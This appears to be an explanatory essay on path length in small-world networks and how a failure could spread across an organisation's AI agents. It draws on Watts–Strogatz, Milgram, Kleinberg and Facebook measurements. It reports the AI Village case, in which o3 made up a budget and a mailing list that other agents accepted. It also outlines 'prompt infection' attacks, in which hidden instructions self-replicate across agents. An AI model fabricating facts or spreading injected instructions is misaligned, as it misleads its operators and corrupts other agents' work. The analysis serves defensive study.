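# Path Length in Small-World Networks and How Far a Failure Spreads Among AI Agents

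## The question, and the terms needed to state it

In a small-world network, most links join near neighbours, yet members are only a few links apart even when the network is large. The distances are short because a small number of long-range links, called shortcuts, join neighbourhoods that would otherwise be far apart. The standard mathematical model creates shortcuts by randomly rewiring a few links of a regular ring. Researchers have found the small-world pattern among film actors who worked together and in the nervous system of a small worm. Organisations now run AI agents in large numbers, which raises two questions about how they are linked. If one agent goes wrong, do shortcuts carry the fault to most of the others within a few steps, and does dividing the network into segments prevent this?

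Suppose a company that makes kitchen appliances runs 1,000 agents. About 150 handle purchasing, 400 answer customers, 200 write and test code, and the other 250 do bookkeeping, stock planning, recruitment and reporting. One morning a purchasing agent reads a supplier's quotation for a heating element and records a unit price of $14 instead of $41. The agent puts the wrong price in its messages and in a price file that other agents read. A stock-planning agent doubles an order because the part looks cheap. A support agent quotes a customer a repair price below cost, and a coding agent copies the figure into a test.

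A thousand agents is a modest number for a large company. Microsoft reported more than 500,000 agents inside its own business in *Introducing the First Frontier Suite built on Intelligence + Trust*. They gave employees some 65,000 responses a day, or about one response per agent every eight days, so a large count can include many agents that do little. Other companies count differently. Gillin (2026), in *AT&T uses agentic AI to reinvent business processes from the ground up*, reports that the telecoms company has nearly 500 automated workflows in production, all run by a fairly small set of agents.

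### Agents, deployments and links

An agent, here, is an AI model that acts through tools and exchanges messages or files with other software, including other agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for Australia's AI Safety Institute by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), adds that an agent works in a loop, in which the model plans a step, acts, observes the result and repeats. A program that calls a language model once and stops is not an agent by this test. The report also counts each running copy as a separate agent, because each has its own context, which is the text available to the model when it produces its next output. The 400 support agents may therefore be copies of three or four designs and still count as 400. A deployment is all the agents, tools and shared stores that one organisation or platform runs together.

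A link is a channel through which one agent's output can become another agent's input. The definition is deliberately broad, so that it includes the price file as well as direct messages. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists shared memory and the document collections that agents search, alongside direct communication, as routes by which errors travel. A chart of which agents message each other would miss the shared memory and document collections, as well as any links that nobody designed. For example, Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, reported that researchers had found 18,000 posts on a German message board from agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's, which were using the board to communicate during a web-retrieval task.

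Some links run one way. If support agents can read the price file but cannot write to it, the false price can pass from purchasing to support, but nothing can pass back. In such a network, the agents that a fault in one agent can reach are not the same as the agents whose faults can reach that agent.

### Six agents, measured

Six of the company's thousand agents are enough to show the measurements. In purchasing, A reads quotations, B writes orders and C keeps the price list. In support, D looks up product facts, E writes to customers and F handles refunds. Within each group, every agent is linked to the other two, forming a triangle. A seventh link, between C and D, joins the two triangles. All the links run both ways.

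The false price starts at A. Crossing one link is a hop, so the price can reach B or C in one hop, D in two, and E or F in three. The distance between two agents is the number of links on the shortest path between them. The distance from A to D is therefore two, even though there is also a longer path through B and C.

The average path length is the distance averaged over all pairs of agents that a path connects. Six agents make 6 × 5 / 2 = 15 pairs.

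| Distance | Pairs | Number of pairs | Sum of distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AB, AC, BC, CD, DE, DF, EF | 7 | 7 |
| 2 | AD, BD, CE, CF | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | AE, AF, BE, BF | 4 | 12 |
| All | | 15 | 27 |

The average path length is 27 / 15 = 1.8. The diameter, the longest distance between any two connected agents, is 3. Published averages may use a slightly different method. *The structure and function of complex networks*, Newman's review of the field, includes each member's distance of zero to itself, which would give 27 / 21, or about 1.29, here. The difference is large for six agents but only 0.2 per cent for 1,000.

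An agent's degree is the number of links it has. C and D have degree three, and the others have degree two. A hub is an agent or shared resource with far more links than most. An agent's clustering is the fraction of pairs of its neighbours that are linked. A's two neighbours, B and C, are linked, so its clustering is 1. C has three neighbours, and only one of the three possible pairs is linked, so its clustering is 1/3. The average over all six agents is 7/9, or about 0.78. Newman gives a second formula, which counts triangles across the whole network and yields 0.6 for the same drawing, so anyone comparing published figures has to check which formula each one uses. A small-world network combines high clustering with an average path length almost as short as that of a random network.

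Segmentation means dividing a deployment into groups and blocking or filtering the links between them. Suppose the company blocks the link between C and D. The false price can now get from A to two other agents instead of five. Yet the average path length falls from 1.8 to 1, because nine of the fifteen pairs no longer have a path between them and the usual convention leaves such pairs out. The remaining six pairs are all at distance one. Newman describes an alternative that avoids this problem by averaging the reciprocals of the distances, counting an unconnected pair as zero, and inverting the result. By that measure, blocking the link raises the network's value from 1.45 to 2.5, as one would expect. Researchers had seldom used this measure when Newman wrote. A short average path length does not by itself show that a fault can spread far, so the number of agents it can reach has to be reported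 as well.

### Passed-on errors, compromised agents and common causes

People use the word "failure" for at least three different events in a deployment, and links matter to only two of them.

The $14 price is a passed-on error, meaning that nobody intended it and the agents that repeat it are working normally. A real case comes from the AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share a group chat. In 2025, four of its agents set out to organise an event. AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* recounts how one of them, OpenAI's o3, made up a budget and then a mailing list of 93 people. When o3 told another agent, Claude Sonnet, to look up the list, Sonnet created an empty file with a matching name. All four agents then searched for the list for four days, while people repeatedly told them it had never existed. AI Digest says this happened because the other agents tend to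 take things at face value and write them to memory. The case is good evidence that agents will accept a false claim from another agent, but it provides no evidence about path length because every agent in a group chat is one hop from every other.

Errors can also arise along the way. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) includes a small experiment in which GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote each of 100 news articles in different styles and then answered factual questions about it. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. GPT-3.5 is an old model, and the experiment used a single chain with no shortcuts. But the result suggests that the support desk may receive a price other than the $14 that purchasing sent.

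A compromised agent is one that somebody has deliberately caused to produce output that makes other agents misbehave. For example, an attacker might hide instructions in the supplier's quotation, worded so that any agent that reads them copies them into its own messages. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes an attack of this type, which Lee and Tiwari demonstrated in 2024 under the name "prompt infection"; each affected agent automatically forwarded the malicious text. An attacker can choose words that give almost any recipient a reason to repeat them, whereas an honest error in the price of a heating element is relevant only to agents that have some use for the price.

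In a common-cause failure, many agents go wrong at once because they share a model or a supplier. Suppose all 1,000 agents run on one model, which misreads the number format on that supplier's quotations. Every agent that opens a quotation records $14, though no message has passed between them. Measurements suggest that agents on one model do fail together. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten agents on the same model had the forecasting power of about 1.4 independent forecasters. Their market was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for one agent alone. The figure of 1.4 matches a standard formula, N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ), where N is the number of agents and ρ is the correlation between their errors, here about 0.68. At the same correlation, the formula gives less than 1.5 even for 1,000 agents.

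Buying models from several companies does less to prevent shared errors than one might hope. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors, though some of the models may have seen some answers in training.

If several hundred agents show the wrong price by noon, an error passed between them can look the same as one with a common cause. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether any agent's output travels through the thing they share. The price file is a link because some agents write to it and others read it, but the model is not, because no agent's message passes through it to another agent. Blocking messages therefore does not fix the model's defects. Timing also helps, because an error that spreads tends to appear near its source first. The two can also combine.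 Reid and colleagues point out that agents on the same model share blind spots, so a receiving agent is less likely to catch the sender's mistake. Mixing models does not solve this either, since the agents in the AI Village came from more than one company.

### The argument in five premises

The worry about small-world deployments often appears as a single step, from short paths to wide damage. Written out, it needs five premises.

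1. Agent deployments have short average paths.
2. Short average paths put most agents within a few hops of any one agent.
3. A fault is likely to cross each link.
4. One exposure is enough to affect an agent.
5. Nothing stops the fault on the way.

Conclusion: one bad agent soon affects most of the deployment.

Network science supports a narrower claim, about speed. Newman observes that a rumour will spread much faster if it needs six steps to get from any person to any other than if it needs a hundred. This assumes that people repeat the rumour. Premises 3, 4 and 5 supply that assumption, and they cannot be established from a map of links.

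Premise 1 is a factual claim about how companies connect their agents, and some layouts would make it false. According to Lorica's *Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments* (2026), DBS Bank prepares credit memos with chains of 70 to 80 specialised agents. If 75 agents passed work strictly down a line, the average distance between two of them would be about 25 links. The network of 626 agents measured in *Emergent Social Structures in Autonomous AI Agent Networks* (2026) does have a small-world core, but about a third of the agents are outside it.

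Premise 2 moves from an average over all pairs to a statement about any starting point. Even among the six agents, the average distance to the other five depends on where you start. It is 1.4 hops from C and 2 from A. The premise also doesn't define "most" or "a few" numerically, so whether a deployment satisfies it can depend on whether "a few" means three hops or five.

The third premise concerns the transmission probability, which is the chance that an affected agent passes the fault across a given link. The support agent who needs a repair price will probably use the $14, but the recruitment agent has no reason to repeat it.

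Premise 4 distinguishes being exposed to the false price from acting on it. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) describes a false claim that enters neighbouring agents' contexts and seems more credible with repeated exposure. If agents need that repetition before they act, a single shortcut may deliver the false price to a distant group without changing what the group does.

Stating the conclusion also requires a measure of "affects". For false statements, *From Spark to Fire* (2026) assigns each agent a probability of having adopted the statement, uses these probabilities to compute how much of the system the error covers, and counts the system as failed when coverage stays above a set threshold for several consecutive rounds. With the threshold at one half, the appliance company would fail if most of its agents adopted the $14 price and kept it. A brief spike that the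 bookkeeping agents corrected within the hour would not count as a failure.

Segmentation weakens premise 5 by putting a barrier on the routes between groups. A complete block also weakens premise 2 because it makes some agents unreachable, as the cut between C and D did. A filter leaves the link in place and is meant to stop only bad traffic, so the paths stay as short as before and the protection depends on what the filter catches. Neither a block nor a filter changes how readily agents inside a group accept one another's output. If purchasing forms one segment of 150 agents, the false price can still reach the other 149.

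## How a few long-range links shorten paths: the Watts–Strogatz model

Premise 1, that agent deployments have short average paths, is appealing largely because of a 1998 result by Watts and Strogatz. At the time, researchers mostly worked with two extreme kinds of network. In a perfectly regular network, members link only to those nearby, so clustering is high and paths are long. A random network has short paths but almost no clustering. *Collective dynamics of 'small-world' networks* showed that a network can have both high clustering and short paths, by moving a few links in a regular network.

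### The rewiring procedure

Suppose the appliance company's 1,000 agents form a ring, with similar jobs next to each other, and each agent has a two-way link to its ten nearest neighbours, five on either side. Distances on a ring are easy to calculate, though no company connects its agents like this. Watts and Strogatz write n for the number of members and k for the number of links per member. Here n = 1,000 and k = 10, which makes nk/2 = 5,000 links in all.

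1. Choose a number p between 0 and 1, the chance of rewiring any one link.
2. Start at any agent and take the link to its nearest clockwise neighbour. With probability p, detach the far end of the link and attach it to an agent picked at random from the whole ring, avoiding duplicate links. Otherwise leave the link where it is.
3. Move one place clockwise and do the same, until the lap is complete.
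4. Make a second lap for the links to second-nearest clockwise neighbours, a third for third-nearest, and so on. With k = 10 this takes five laps, which cover every link exactly once.

The procedure rewires 5,000p links on average but keeps the total number of links fixed, so any change in the paths comes from where the links go. At p = 0 the ring is unchanged, and at p = 1 the result is close to a random network. *Rethinking Multi-Agent Intelligence Through the Lens of Small-World Networks* (2025) uses small-world networks to set which language models exchange arguments in a debate.

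Watts and Strogatz follow two quantities as p rises. L(p) is the average path length, and C(p) is the clustering averaged over all members.

On the untouched ring, L is about n/2k. The farthest agent is n/2 places away and each hop covers at most k/2 places, so the longest trip takes n/k hops. The average trip takes about half that, or 50 hops here. A formula for the ring in Barrat and Weigt's *On the properties of small-world network models* gives the exact figure, 50.45. Clustering is about 3/4 when k is large. For k = 10 it is 2/3, because 30 of the 45 pairs among an agent's ten neighbours are linked.

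In a random network, L is about ln n / ln k, where ln is the natural logarithm. An agent reaches about k others in one hop, k² in two and k³ in three, so it reaches all n agents after about L hops, where k^L = n. For 1,000 agents with ten links each, L is about 3. Clustering is only about k/n, or 0.01 in this example, because two neighbours of an agent are no more likely to be linked than any other two agents.

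Average path length also grows much faster with size in the ring than in the random network. If the company expands to 10,000 agents with ten links each, the ring's average rises from 50 hops to 500, while the random network's rises from about 3 to about 4. Both estimates assume that n is much larger than k, and that k is much larger than ln n so that the random network stays connected. The second condition holds only loosely here, since k is 10 and ln 1,000 is 6.9.

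### What happens between the extremes

Watts and Strogatz simulated this case, with n = 1,000 and k = 10, and averaged 20 runs for each value of p. Newman gives some of the path lengths, in hops, in *Models of the Small World*. The table below combines them with estimates of the clustering.

| Share of links rewired (p) | Links rewired, on average | Average path length L(p) | Clustering C(p) |
|---|---|---|---|
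| 0 | 0 | 50 | 0.67 |
| 1/64 | 78 | 7.4 | 0.64 |
| 1/4 | 1,250 | 3.6 | 0.28 |
| Random network | | 3.2 | 0.01 |

The clustering estimates for the rewired networks use Barrat and Weigt's approximation, C(p) ≈ C(0) × (1 − p)³. The factor is cubed because a triangle survives only if all three of its links stay in place, and each stays with probability 1 − p. Barrat and Weigt checked the approximation against simulations and found very small differences.

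With 78 of the 5,000 links rewired, the average path has fallen by 85 per cent and clustering by only 5 per cent. A small-world network has this combination of short paths and high clustering. With a quarter of the links moved, clustering is still about 28 times that of the random network. Watts and Strogatz got similar results when they started from other regular networks and used other ways of rewiring. The one requirement they found was that the moved links must typically join members that would otherwise be much farther apart than they would be in a random network.

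L starts to fall as early as p ≈ 2/(nk), when the network has one shortcut on average, according to Albert and Barabási's *Statistical Mechanics of Complex Networks*. For the company, that is one rewired link in 5,000.

### Why one link shortens so many paths

If the agents are numbered from 0 to 999 around the ring, a new link between agents 0 and 500 directly connects two agents that were 100 hops apart. It also shortens paths between the agents near each end. There are 101 agents within 50 places of agent 0, counting agent 0 itself, and another 101 within 50 places of agent 500. A trip from one group to the other used to take between 80 and 100 hops. It now takes at most 21, with up to ten to reach the new link, one to cross it and up to ten on the other side. This one link therefore shortens the paths between 101 × 101 = 10,201 pairs of agents by about three-quarters or more.

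A shortcut placed at random usually spans less than half the ring, so its average effect is smaller. According to the figures in Newman and Watts (1999), *Scaling and percolation in the small-world network model*, one shortcut cuts the average path by a sixth, from 50 hops to about 42 in the company's ring. Five shortcuts cut it to just under half its original length. The first shortcut therefore shortens the average path more than the fifth does, because later ones often join places that earlier ones have already brought closer together.

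Clustering changes so little because moving a link breaks only the triangles that contained it. In this ring, each link belongs to between four and eight triangles. Rewiring one can alter the clustering of only 7 to 11 of the 1,000 agents: the two it used to join, the one it now reaches, and the third agent in each broken triangle. The rest keep the same neighbours and the same links among those neighbours, though many are now much closer to distant parts of the ring.

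Watts and Strogatz call the change "almost undetectable" at the local level. An agent at one end of a new shortcut can see that it has a new contact, but it cannot tell from its own links how much closer the rest of the deployment has become. An administrator who reviews permissions one agent at a time cannot tell either. If a support agent gains access to one coding agent's output, the permission may look harmless for both of them, and only a map of the whole deployment would show that support and coding had been 60 hops apart.

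### Three real networks

To see whether the pattern also occurs in real networks, Watts and Strogatz measured three with complete data and compared each with a random network of the same size and average degree. The first links actors who have appeared in a film together. The second is the high-voltage power grid of the western United States, whose members are generators, transformers and substations. The third is the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, whose members are neurons.

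| | Film actors | Power grid | *C. elegans* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members (n) | 225,226 | 4,941 | 282 |
| Links per member (k) | 61 | 2.67 | 14 |
| Average path length | 3.65 | 18.7 | 2.65 |
| Same, random network | 2.99 | 12.4 | 2.25 |
| Clustering | 0.79 | 0.080 | 0.28 |
| Same, random network | 0.00027 | 0.005 | 0.05 |

The value of 0.005 for the power grid's random clustering looks like a misprint. The estimate k/n gives about 0.0005, which is the value Newman prints. The correction makes the contrast with the real grid stronger.

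Paths in all three networks are only 18 to 51 per cent longer than in the random ones, and clustering is far higher. Watts and Strogatz concluded that this pattern is probably common among large, sparse networks in nature, and they expected it to be widespread in man-made systems too. Three examples are weak evidence for such a broad expectation, though they did not pick the networks for their results.

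The power grid counts as a small-world network, yet two of its members are nearly 19 hops apart on average. Small-world path lengths are judged against those of a random network of the same size and degree, and a random network whose members average fewer than three links each has fairly long paths itself. Even if a deployment is a small-world network, its agents may not be within a few hops of each other, so the number of hops has to be measured separately.

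Part of the film network's clustering of 0.79 comes from how its links are defined. Any two actors in the same film are linked, so every cast is a group in which everybody is a neighbour of everybody else. The same would happen on a map of agents that linked any two agents in the same group chat.

Watts and Strogatz treated every link as two-way and equally strong, which they describe as a crude approximation. Where links between agents run only one way, real distances are at least as long as those on a two-way map. The film data cover only the largest connected group, about 90 per cent of the actors in the database.

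### A formula for the number of shortcuts

The simulations show that a small share of rewired links is enough, but not how the number needed depends on the size of the network. In *Mean-field solution of the small-world network model*, Newman, Moore and Watts derived a formula for a slightly different version of the model, which adds shortcuts as extra links and leaves the ring whole. Newman and Watts had introduced this version because rewiring can detach part of the ring, which makes the distance to that part, and therefore the average distance, infinite. The two versions behave almost identically when there are few shortcuts. The new version also resembles what happens when a company connects its recruitment agents to a new file, since the company rarely removes an old connection in exchange.

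Watts and Strogatz use k for the total number of links per member, which is ten in the company's ring, while Newman, Moore and Watts use it for the number of neighbours on each side, which is five. The untouched ring's average path length is n/2k in the first notation and n/4k in the second, and both give 50 hops. From here on, k is the number on each side. The symbol x is the number of shortcuts in the whole network, averaged over many randomly generated networks, so it need not be a whole number.

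The derivation starts from one agent and moves outward hop by hop, as the false price would if it crossed every link. On a ring without shortcuts, the reached agents form a single stretch that grows by k places per hop at each end. A shortcut starts a new stretch elsewhere, which also grows at both ends. The unreached agents then lie in several gaps between the stretches, and more gaps mean more places where the spread can advance at once.

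Let u be the share of agents not yet reached and g the number of gaps. Every gap shrinks by k agents at each of its two ends, so u falls by 2kg/n per hop. The number of gaps changes for two reasons:

- It rises when the spread meets a shortcut whose other end is in a gap, because the new stretch splits that gap in two. On average this happens 4kxgu/n times per hop.
- It falls when the two ends of a gap meet. On average this happens 2kg(g − 1)/(un) times per hop.

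Dividing the equation for g by the equation for u removes the hop count and leaves one that can be solved directly. Since g = 1 and u = 1 at the start, the solution is

g = 1 + 2x · u(1 − u).

With ten shortcuts, the number of gaps grows from one at the start to six by the time the price has reached half of the agents. The price is then reaching 2 × 5 × 6 = 60 new agents per hop, compared with ten on the plain ring. After that, the number of gaps falls as the stretches merge.

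The average distance from the starting agent equals the share of agents not yet reached, added up over all hops. Treating that sum as an integral gives the average path length:

average path = (n/k) · f(x), where f(x) = artanh(√(x/(x + 2))) / (2√(x² + 2x)).

Here artanh is the inverse hyperbolic tangent, artanh(y) = ½ ln((1 + y)/(1 − y)). As x approaches zero, f approaches 1/4, which gives the plain ring's average path length of n/4k. When x is large, f is close to ln(2x)/(4x), so the average path length keeps falling as shortcuts are added, but each new shortcut reduces it by less.

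For the company, n/k = 1,000/5 = 200, and the formula gives these values.

| Shortcuts, on average (x) | f(x) | Average path, 200 × f(x) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 50 hops |
| 3.5 | 0.124 | 25 hops |
| 10 | 0.070 | 14 hops |
| 44 | 0.025 | 5 hops |

By this formula, 3.5 shortcuts halve the average path and 44 cut it to a tenth.

### Number and share

The network's size and the number of local neighbours appear in front of f(x) but not inside it, so the relative shortening depends on the number of shortcuts, not on their share of all links. A ring of 100,000 agents with five neighbours on each side has an average path of 5,000 hops, and 3.5 shortcuts would halve that too, although they are now about one link in 140,000. Barrat and Weigt found the same in simulations. In large networks, the share of links they had to rewire to halve the average path was inversely proportional to the network's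 size, so the number of rewired links stayed the same.

Even after being halved from 5,000 hops, the average path is 2,500 hops long. Barrat and Weigt prove that if the number of rewired links is fixed, the average path still grows in proportion to the size of the network. For it to grow only logarithmically, as in a random network, the number of shortcuts has to grow with the number of agents. With one shortcut for every 1,000 links on the ring, the formula gives an average of about 69 hops for 100,000 agents and 76 for 200,000. Without shortcuts, the same doubling would add 5,000 hops.

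"A few shortcuts" can therefore mean a handful or a small percentage of all the links. A handful sharply reduces the average path length of any large ring, but reducing it to a few hops takes a small percentage, which may be thousands of links in a large deployment.

### Where the formula reads low

The formula underestimates path lengths for two reasons. The first is that the derivation uses average numbers of gaps and agents, whereas real networks vary around those averages. Newman and colleagues expected this to matter most when there is about one shortcut. At x = 1 the formula gives 38 hops for the company, while Newman and Watts's exact result for a single shortcut gives about 42. The error persists with more shortcuts. On the simulated curve that Newman reports, halving the average path length takes about 5.5 shortcuts instead of 3.5, and cutting it to a tenth takes 56 instead of 44.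 Newman and Watts also give an approximate curve that follows the simulations closely. It puts the company's average at a little over 30 hops with 3.5 shortcuts and a little under 20 with ten, compared with 25 and 14 from the formula.

The second reason is that the derivation gives shortcuts a length of zero. The resulting error is small when a path takes 40 hops and uses one shortcut, but large when a path takes four hops and two of them are shortcuts. With 78 shortcuts, the formula gives 3.2 hops, less than half the 7.4 in the simulation of the rewired ring. With 1,250, it gives 0.3 hops, which is impossible because two different agents are always at least one hop apart.

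The simulated values are the ones to use when judging whether a fault is within a few hops of most agents. Based on those values, a thousand-agent ring appears to need around 80 shortcuts to reach an average of seven or eight hops. The formula still helps explain why the number of shortcuts matters, and it gives rough estimates while paths are long.

### Shortcuts of limited range

In both versions of the model, a shortcut can connect to any node on the ring. Links between agents are probably less random. A purchasing group, for example, has more reason to exchange files with stock planning than with recruitment, so most links beyond an agent's own group may reach only nearby groups.

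Jia and Kulkarni, in *On the structural properties of small-world networks*, tested what happens when shortcuts have a maximum length. They set the limit as a fraction r of the longest possible span, which is half the ring, and made every length up to the limit equally likely. Paths still became short as long as r times the number of shortcuts was much greater than one. For a ring of ten million members with 40,000 shortcuts, their fitted formula gives an average path of about 740 hops when shortcuts can go anywhere, and about 960 when they can span at most a tenth of the longest distance. The plain ring, in which each member links only to the next one on either side, averages 2.5 million hops.

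This is because a path can use several medium-length shortcuts in a row. The false price might go from purchasing to stock planning, then to bookkeeping, and then to reporting, even if no link joins purchasing directly to reporting.

Jia and Kulkarni also found that as they enlarged the network with r fixed, the average path first rose, then fell for a while, and then rose again slowly. The average path fell even as the network grew because a fixed fraction of a larger ring is a longer distance, and a larger ring also has more shortcuts.

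If the limit on a link's reach is instead a fixed number of places, the average path grows in proportion to the network, as it does on a plain ring, but more slowly. In one set of simulations, it rose by about four hops for every 100 members added, compared with 25 on the plain ring. Paths in a growing deployment therefore stay short only if its longest links also reach farther as it grows.

A limit on shortcut length can also be gradual, with long shortcuts rarer than short ones. *Transitions in spatial networks* (Barthelemy, 2018) describes this with a rule in which the probability of a shortcut falls as a power of its length. On a ring, the critical power is two, so a shortcut twice as long is a quarter as likely. If the probability falls faster than that, long shortcuts are too scarce to connect distant parts of a large ring, and the small-world effect disappears.

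## Six degrees of separation, and what an average distance says about reach

The belief that human society is a small world is older than Watts and Strogatz's model, and comes largely from letter experiments that the psychologist Stanley Milgram began in the 1960s. John Guare's 1990 play *Six Degrees of Separation* gave the result its popular name. The experiments measured something narrower than the popular reading, which is that anyone can reach anyone else in about six steps. That reading is close to premise 2, which holds that short average paths put most agents within a few hops of any one agent.

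### Letters and emails

In 1967 Milgram reported that letters from Nebraska had reached a stranger in Massachusetts through a median of five intermediaries. Travers and Milgram published fuller figures two years later in *An Experimental Study of the Small World Problem*. They recruited 296 volunteers, 196 in Nebraska and 100 in the Boston area, and gave each a folder meant for a stockbroker who worked in Boston and lived in the suburb of Sharon. Volunteers who did not know him had to send the folder to someone they knew on first-name terms who was more likely to know him, and each recipient got the same instructions.

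Of the 296 folders, 217 got past the first person and 64 (22 per cent) reached the target. Those 64 passed through an average of 5.2 intermediaries, or 6.2 hops, because a path has one more hop than it has intermediaries. Nearly half of them came through three of the target's acquaintances, including a clothing merchant in Sharon who delivered 16.

*An experimental study of search in global social networks* (Dodds, Muhamad and Watts, 2003) repeated the experiment by email. More than 60,000 people tried to reach one of 18 targets in 13 countries, including an archive inspector in Estonia, a police officer in Australia and a vet in the Norwegian army. The lecture slides *Small-world networks* (Dodds, 2021) reproduce the main results. Of 24,163 chains, 384 (1.6 per cent) reached their target, taking 4.05 hops on average. (The rate of 0.4 per cent that also appears in print comes from dividing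 the same 384 by 98,847, the number of times the study assigned a person to a target.) One target, an American professor, received 168 of the 384, while nobody reached the targets in Bandung and Split. No single acquaintance of any target delivered more than 5 per cent of the messages, so the three busy intermediaries in the letter study may have been peculiar to that stockbroker.

### Why most chains died

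In the letter study, about 75 per cent of the people holding a folder sent it on. In the email study, the figure after the first step was about 37 per cent. For a six-hop chain to finish, six people in a row have to act:

- at 75 per cent per step, 0.75⁶ = 0.178, so about 18 chains in 100 finish;
- at 37 per cent per step, 0.37⁶ = 0.0026, so about 26 chains in 10,000 finish.

Halving the rate at each step cuts the number of completed chains by a factor of about 70, even though the paths stay the same length.

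The email study offers some evidence that the chains did not fail for lack of a short path. When the researchers asked people why they had not forwarded the message, fewer than 0.3 per cent said that they could not think of a suitable recipient. The dropout rate also stayed almost constant along the chains after the first step. Both findings suggest that most people did not bother to forward the message. A critic quoted in *Social Search in “Small-World” Experiments* (Goel, Muhamad and Watts, 2009) instead reads the low completion rates as a sign that society consists of many small, loosely connected worlds.

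The dropouts also distort the average length. With a 37 per cent chance of continuing at each step, a four-hop chain is about 50 times as likely to finish as an eight-hop chain, so the completed chains are mostly short. Goel and colleagues corrected for this by weighting each completed chain by one divided by its chance of finishing, so that a chain with one chance in 50 counts as 50 chains. They applied the method to 162,328 email chains, from the 2003 experiment and a later one, and estimated that without dropouts the median chain would have taken seven hops. Their estimate of the mean was 22, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 4.5 to 57.5. The interval is wide because a few long chains carry very large weights. Still, the gap between median and mean suggests that some pairs of people would have needed very long chains.

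The letters have a second bias in the opposite direction. Participants could not see the whole network and did not always choose the best next person, so the letters often took longer routes than the shortest path. Travers and Milgram therefore describe their result as an upper limit on the number of intermediaries needed. Researchers needed a map of the network to measure shortest paths.

### The Facebook map

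*Four Degrees of Separation* (Backstrom, Boldi and colleagues, 2011) mapped the 721 million people who were active on Facebook in May 2011 and the 69 billion friendships between them. A program estimated how many users lay within one hop of each user, then within two, then within three. Each round used the results of the last, because a user's three-hop circle consists of the user and all the friends' two-hop circles combined. Nobody had to forward anything, so the study has no completion rate.

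The average distance was 4.74 hops, or 3.74 people in between, and 92 per cent of connected pairs were within five hops. *When Six Degrees of Separation Meets Online Social Networks* (2022), a survey of such measurements, reports that most social platforms now have fewer than six degrees of separation.

The average distance between Facebook users fell as the network grew. Backstrom and colleagues reconstructed the network of January 2008, when it had 56 million users and an average distance of 5.28. By May 2011 there were almost 13 times as many users, but the average number of friends per user had risen from 76 to 190. In the Watts–Strogatz model, where the number of links per member stays fixed, growth lengthens paths. If a company keeps giving its agents access to more files and colleagues, paths may shorten even as the number of agents grows.

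The average distance also depends on what counts as a link. An earlier study of 180 million Microsoft Messenger users found an average of 6.6. Backstrom and colleagues point out that this study linked two people only if they had communicated during one particular month, whereas a Facebook friendship counts whether or not anyone uses it. For agents, a map of permissions resembles the Facebook data, and a map of one month's message logs resembles the Messenger data. The permissions map will normally show shorter distances because it includes links that no agent used that month.

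### Finding a path with local knowledge

For any of Milgram's letters to arrive, short paths had to exist, and people who knew only their own acquaintances had to find them. Kleinberg proved in *The Small-World Phenomenon* (2000) that a network can have short paths that people with only this local knowledge cannot find.

In Kleinberg's model, the members sit on a square grid with n members along each side. Each member has links to its neighbours and a few shortcuts to other members. The member holding the message knows the target's position on the grid and where its own links lead, but doesn't know the shortcuts of members who have never held the message.

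If the shortcuts lead to random places anywhere on the grid, short paths exist between all pairs, with lengths that grow only as a power of the logarithm of n. Yet under any forwarding rule, the average number of hops to deliver a message grows at least as fast as n^(2/3). A zone extending n^(2/3) places in each direction from the target contains roughly n^(4/3) of the n² members, so a random shortcut lands in it with probability about n^(−2/3). The message therefore passes through about n^(2/3) members before reaching one with a shortcut into the zone. If it enters the zone without such a shortcut, it still has about n^(2/3) local steps to go.

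Searching is fast if the probability of a shortcut is inversely proportional to the square of its length. If each holder then passes the message to the contact nearest the target, the average number of hops grows no faster than (log n)². When the side of the grid grows from a thousand members to a million, n^(2/3) rises a hundredfold, but (log n)² rises only fourfold. Kleinberg also proved that no other power allows comparably fast searching. On a ring, fast searching requires a power of one, whereas short paths exist for any power below two.

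Real social networks seem to provide the clues that this kind of search needs. Watts (2004) concludes in *The “New” Science of Networks* that they are searchable as well as small. In the email study, senders in successful chains chose 37 per cent of recipients for working in a profession similar to the target's, compared with 8 per cent in unsuccessful chains.

A fault that copies itself over every link reaches every agent at distance one after one hop, and every agent at distance two after two hops. One of the copies always takes the shortest path, so no agent has to know that path or search for it. Computer scientists call this breadth-first search, and Kleinberg notes that it easily finds the shortest chain for anyone with a full map. Goel and colleagues make the same distinction between spreading and searching with the example of sexually transmitted disease, which spreads without anyone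 intending or even noticing it.

If the purchasing agent at the appliance company sends the $14 price to all its contacts, and they do the same, the price spreads this way. An attacker who wants one hidden instruction to reach the agent that approves payments, without leaving copies everywhere, is more like Milgram's volunteers. Copying also makes up for some failed transmissions. A letter chain ended when one person ignored the folder, but an agent with ten links makes ten attempts, so whether a fault dies out depends on the number of links as well as the chance of crossing each one.

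### From an average to a number of agents

To get from an average distance to a claim about most agents, one can use Markov's inequality. It applies to any quantity that is never negative, and it limits the share of cases that reach some value a:

share of cases at a or above ≤ average / a.

If the average distance is 3 hops, at most 3/6, or half, of the pairs can be six or more hops apart. If more than half were, those pairs alone would raise the average above 3, even if every other pair were at distance zero. Since distances are whole numbers, at least half of the pairs are within five hops.

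Two different agents are always at least one hop apart, which allows a slightly stronger result. Subtracting one from every distance leaves an average of 2, and a pair six hops apart now counts as five. At most 2/5 of the pairs can then be six or more hops apart, so at least 60 per cent are within five hops of each other.

The guarantee weakens quickly as the average rises. The thousand-agent ring with 78 rewired links had an average path of 7.4 hops. At that average, Markov's inequality doesn't guarantee that any pairs are within five hops of each other, and it takes 13 hops to guarantee half of the pairs.

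In real networks, the share of pairs within a given distance can be much higher than the guaranteed minimum. For Facebook's average of 4.74, the inequality guarantees only that 25 per cent of pairs are within five hops, but the measured share was 92 per cent. Cantelli's inequality also uses the variance, which is only 0.41, and raises the guaranteed share to 79 per cent. A company with a complete map of its agents can instead count the pairs within five hops directly.

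### A badly placed starting agent

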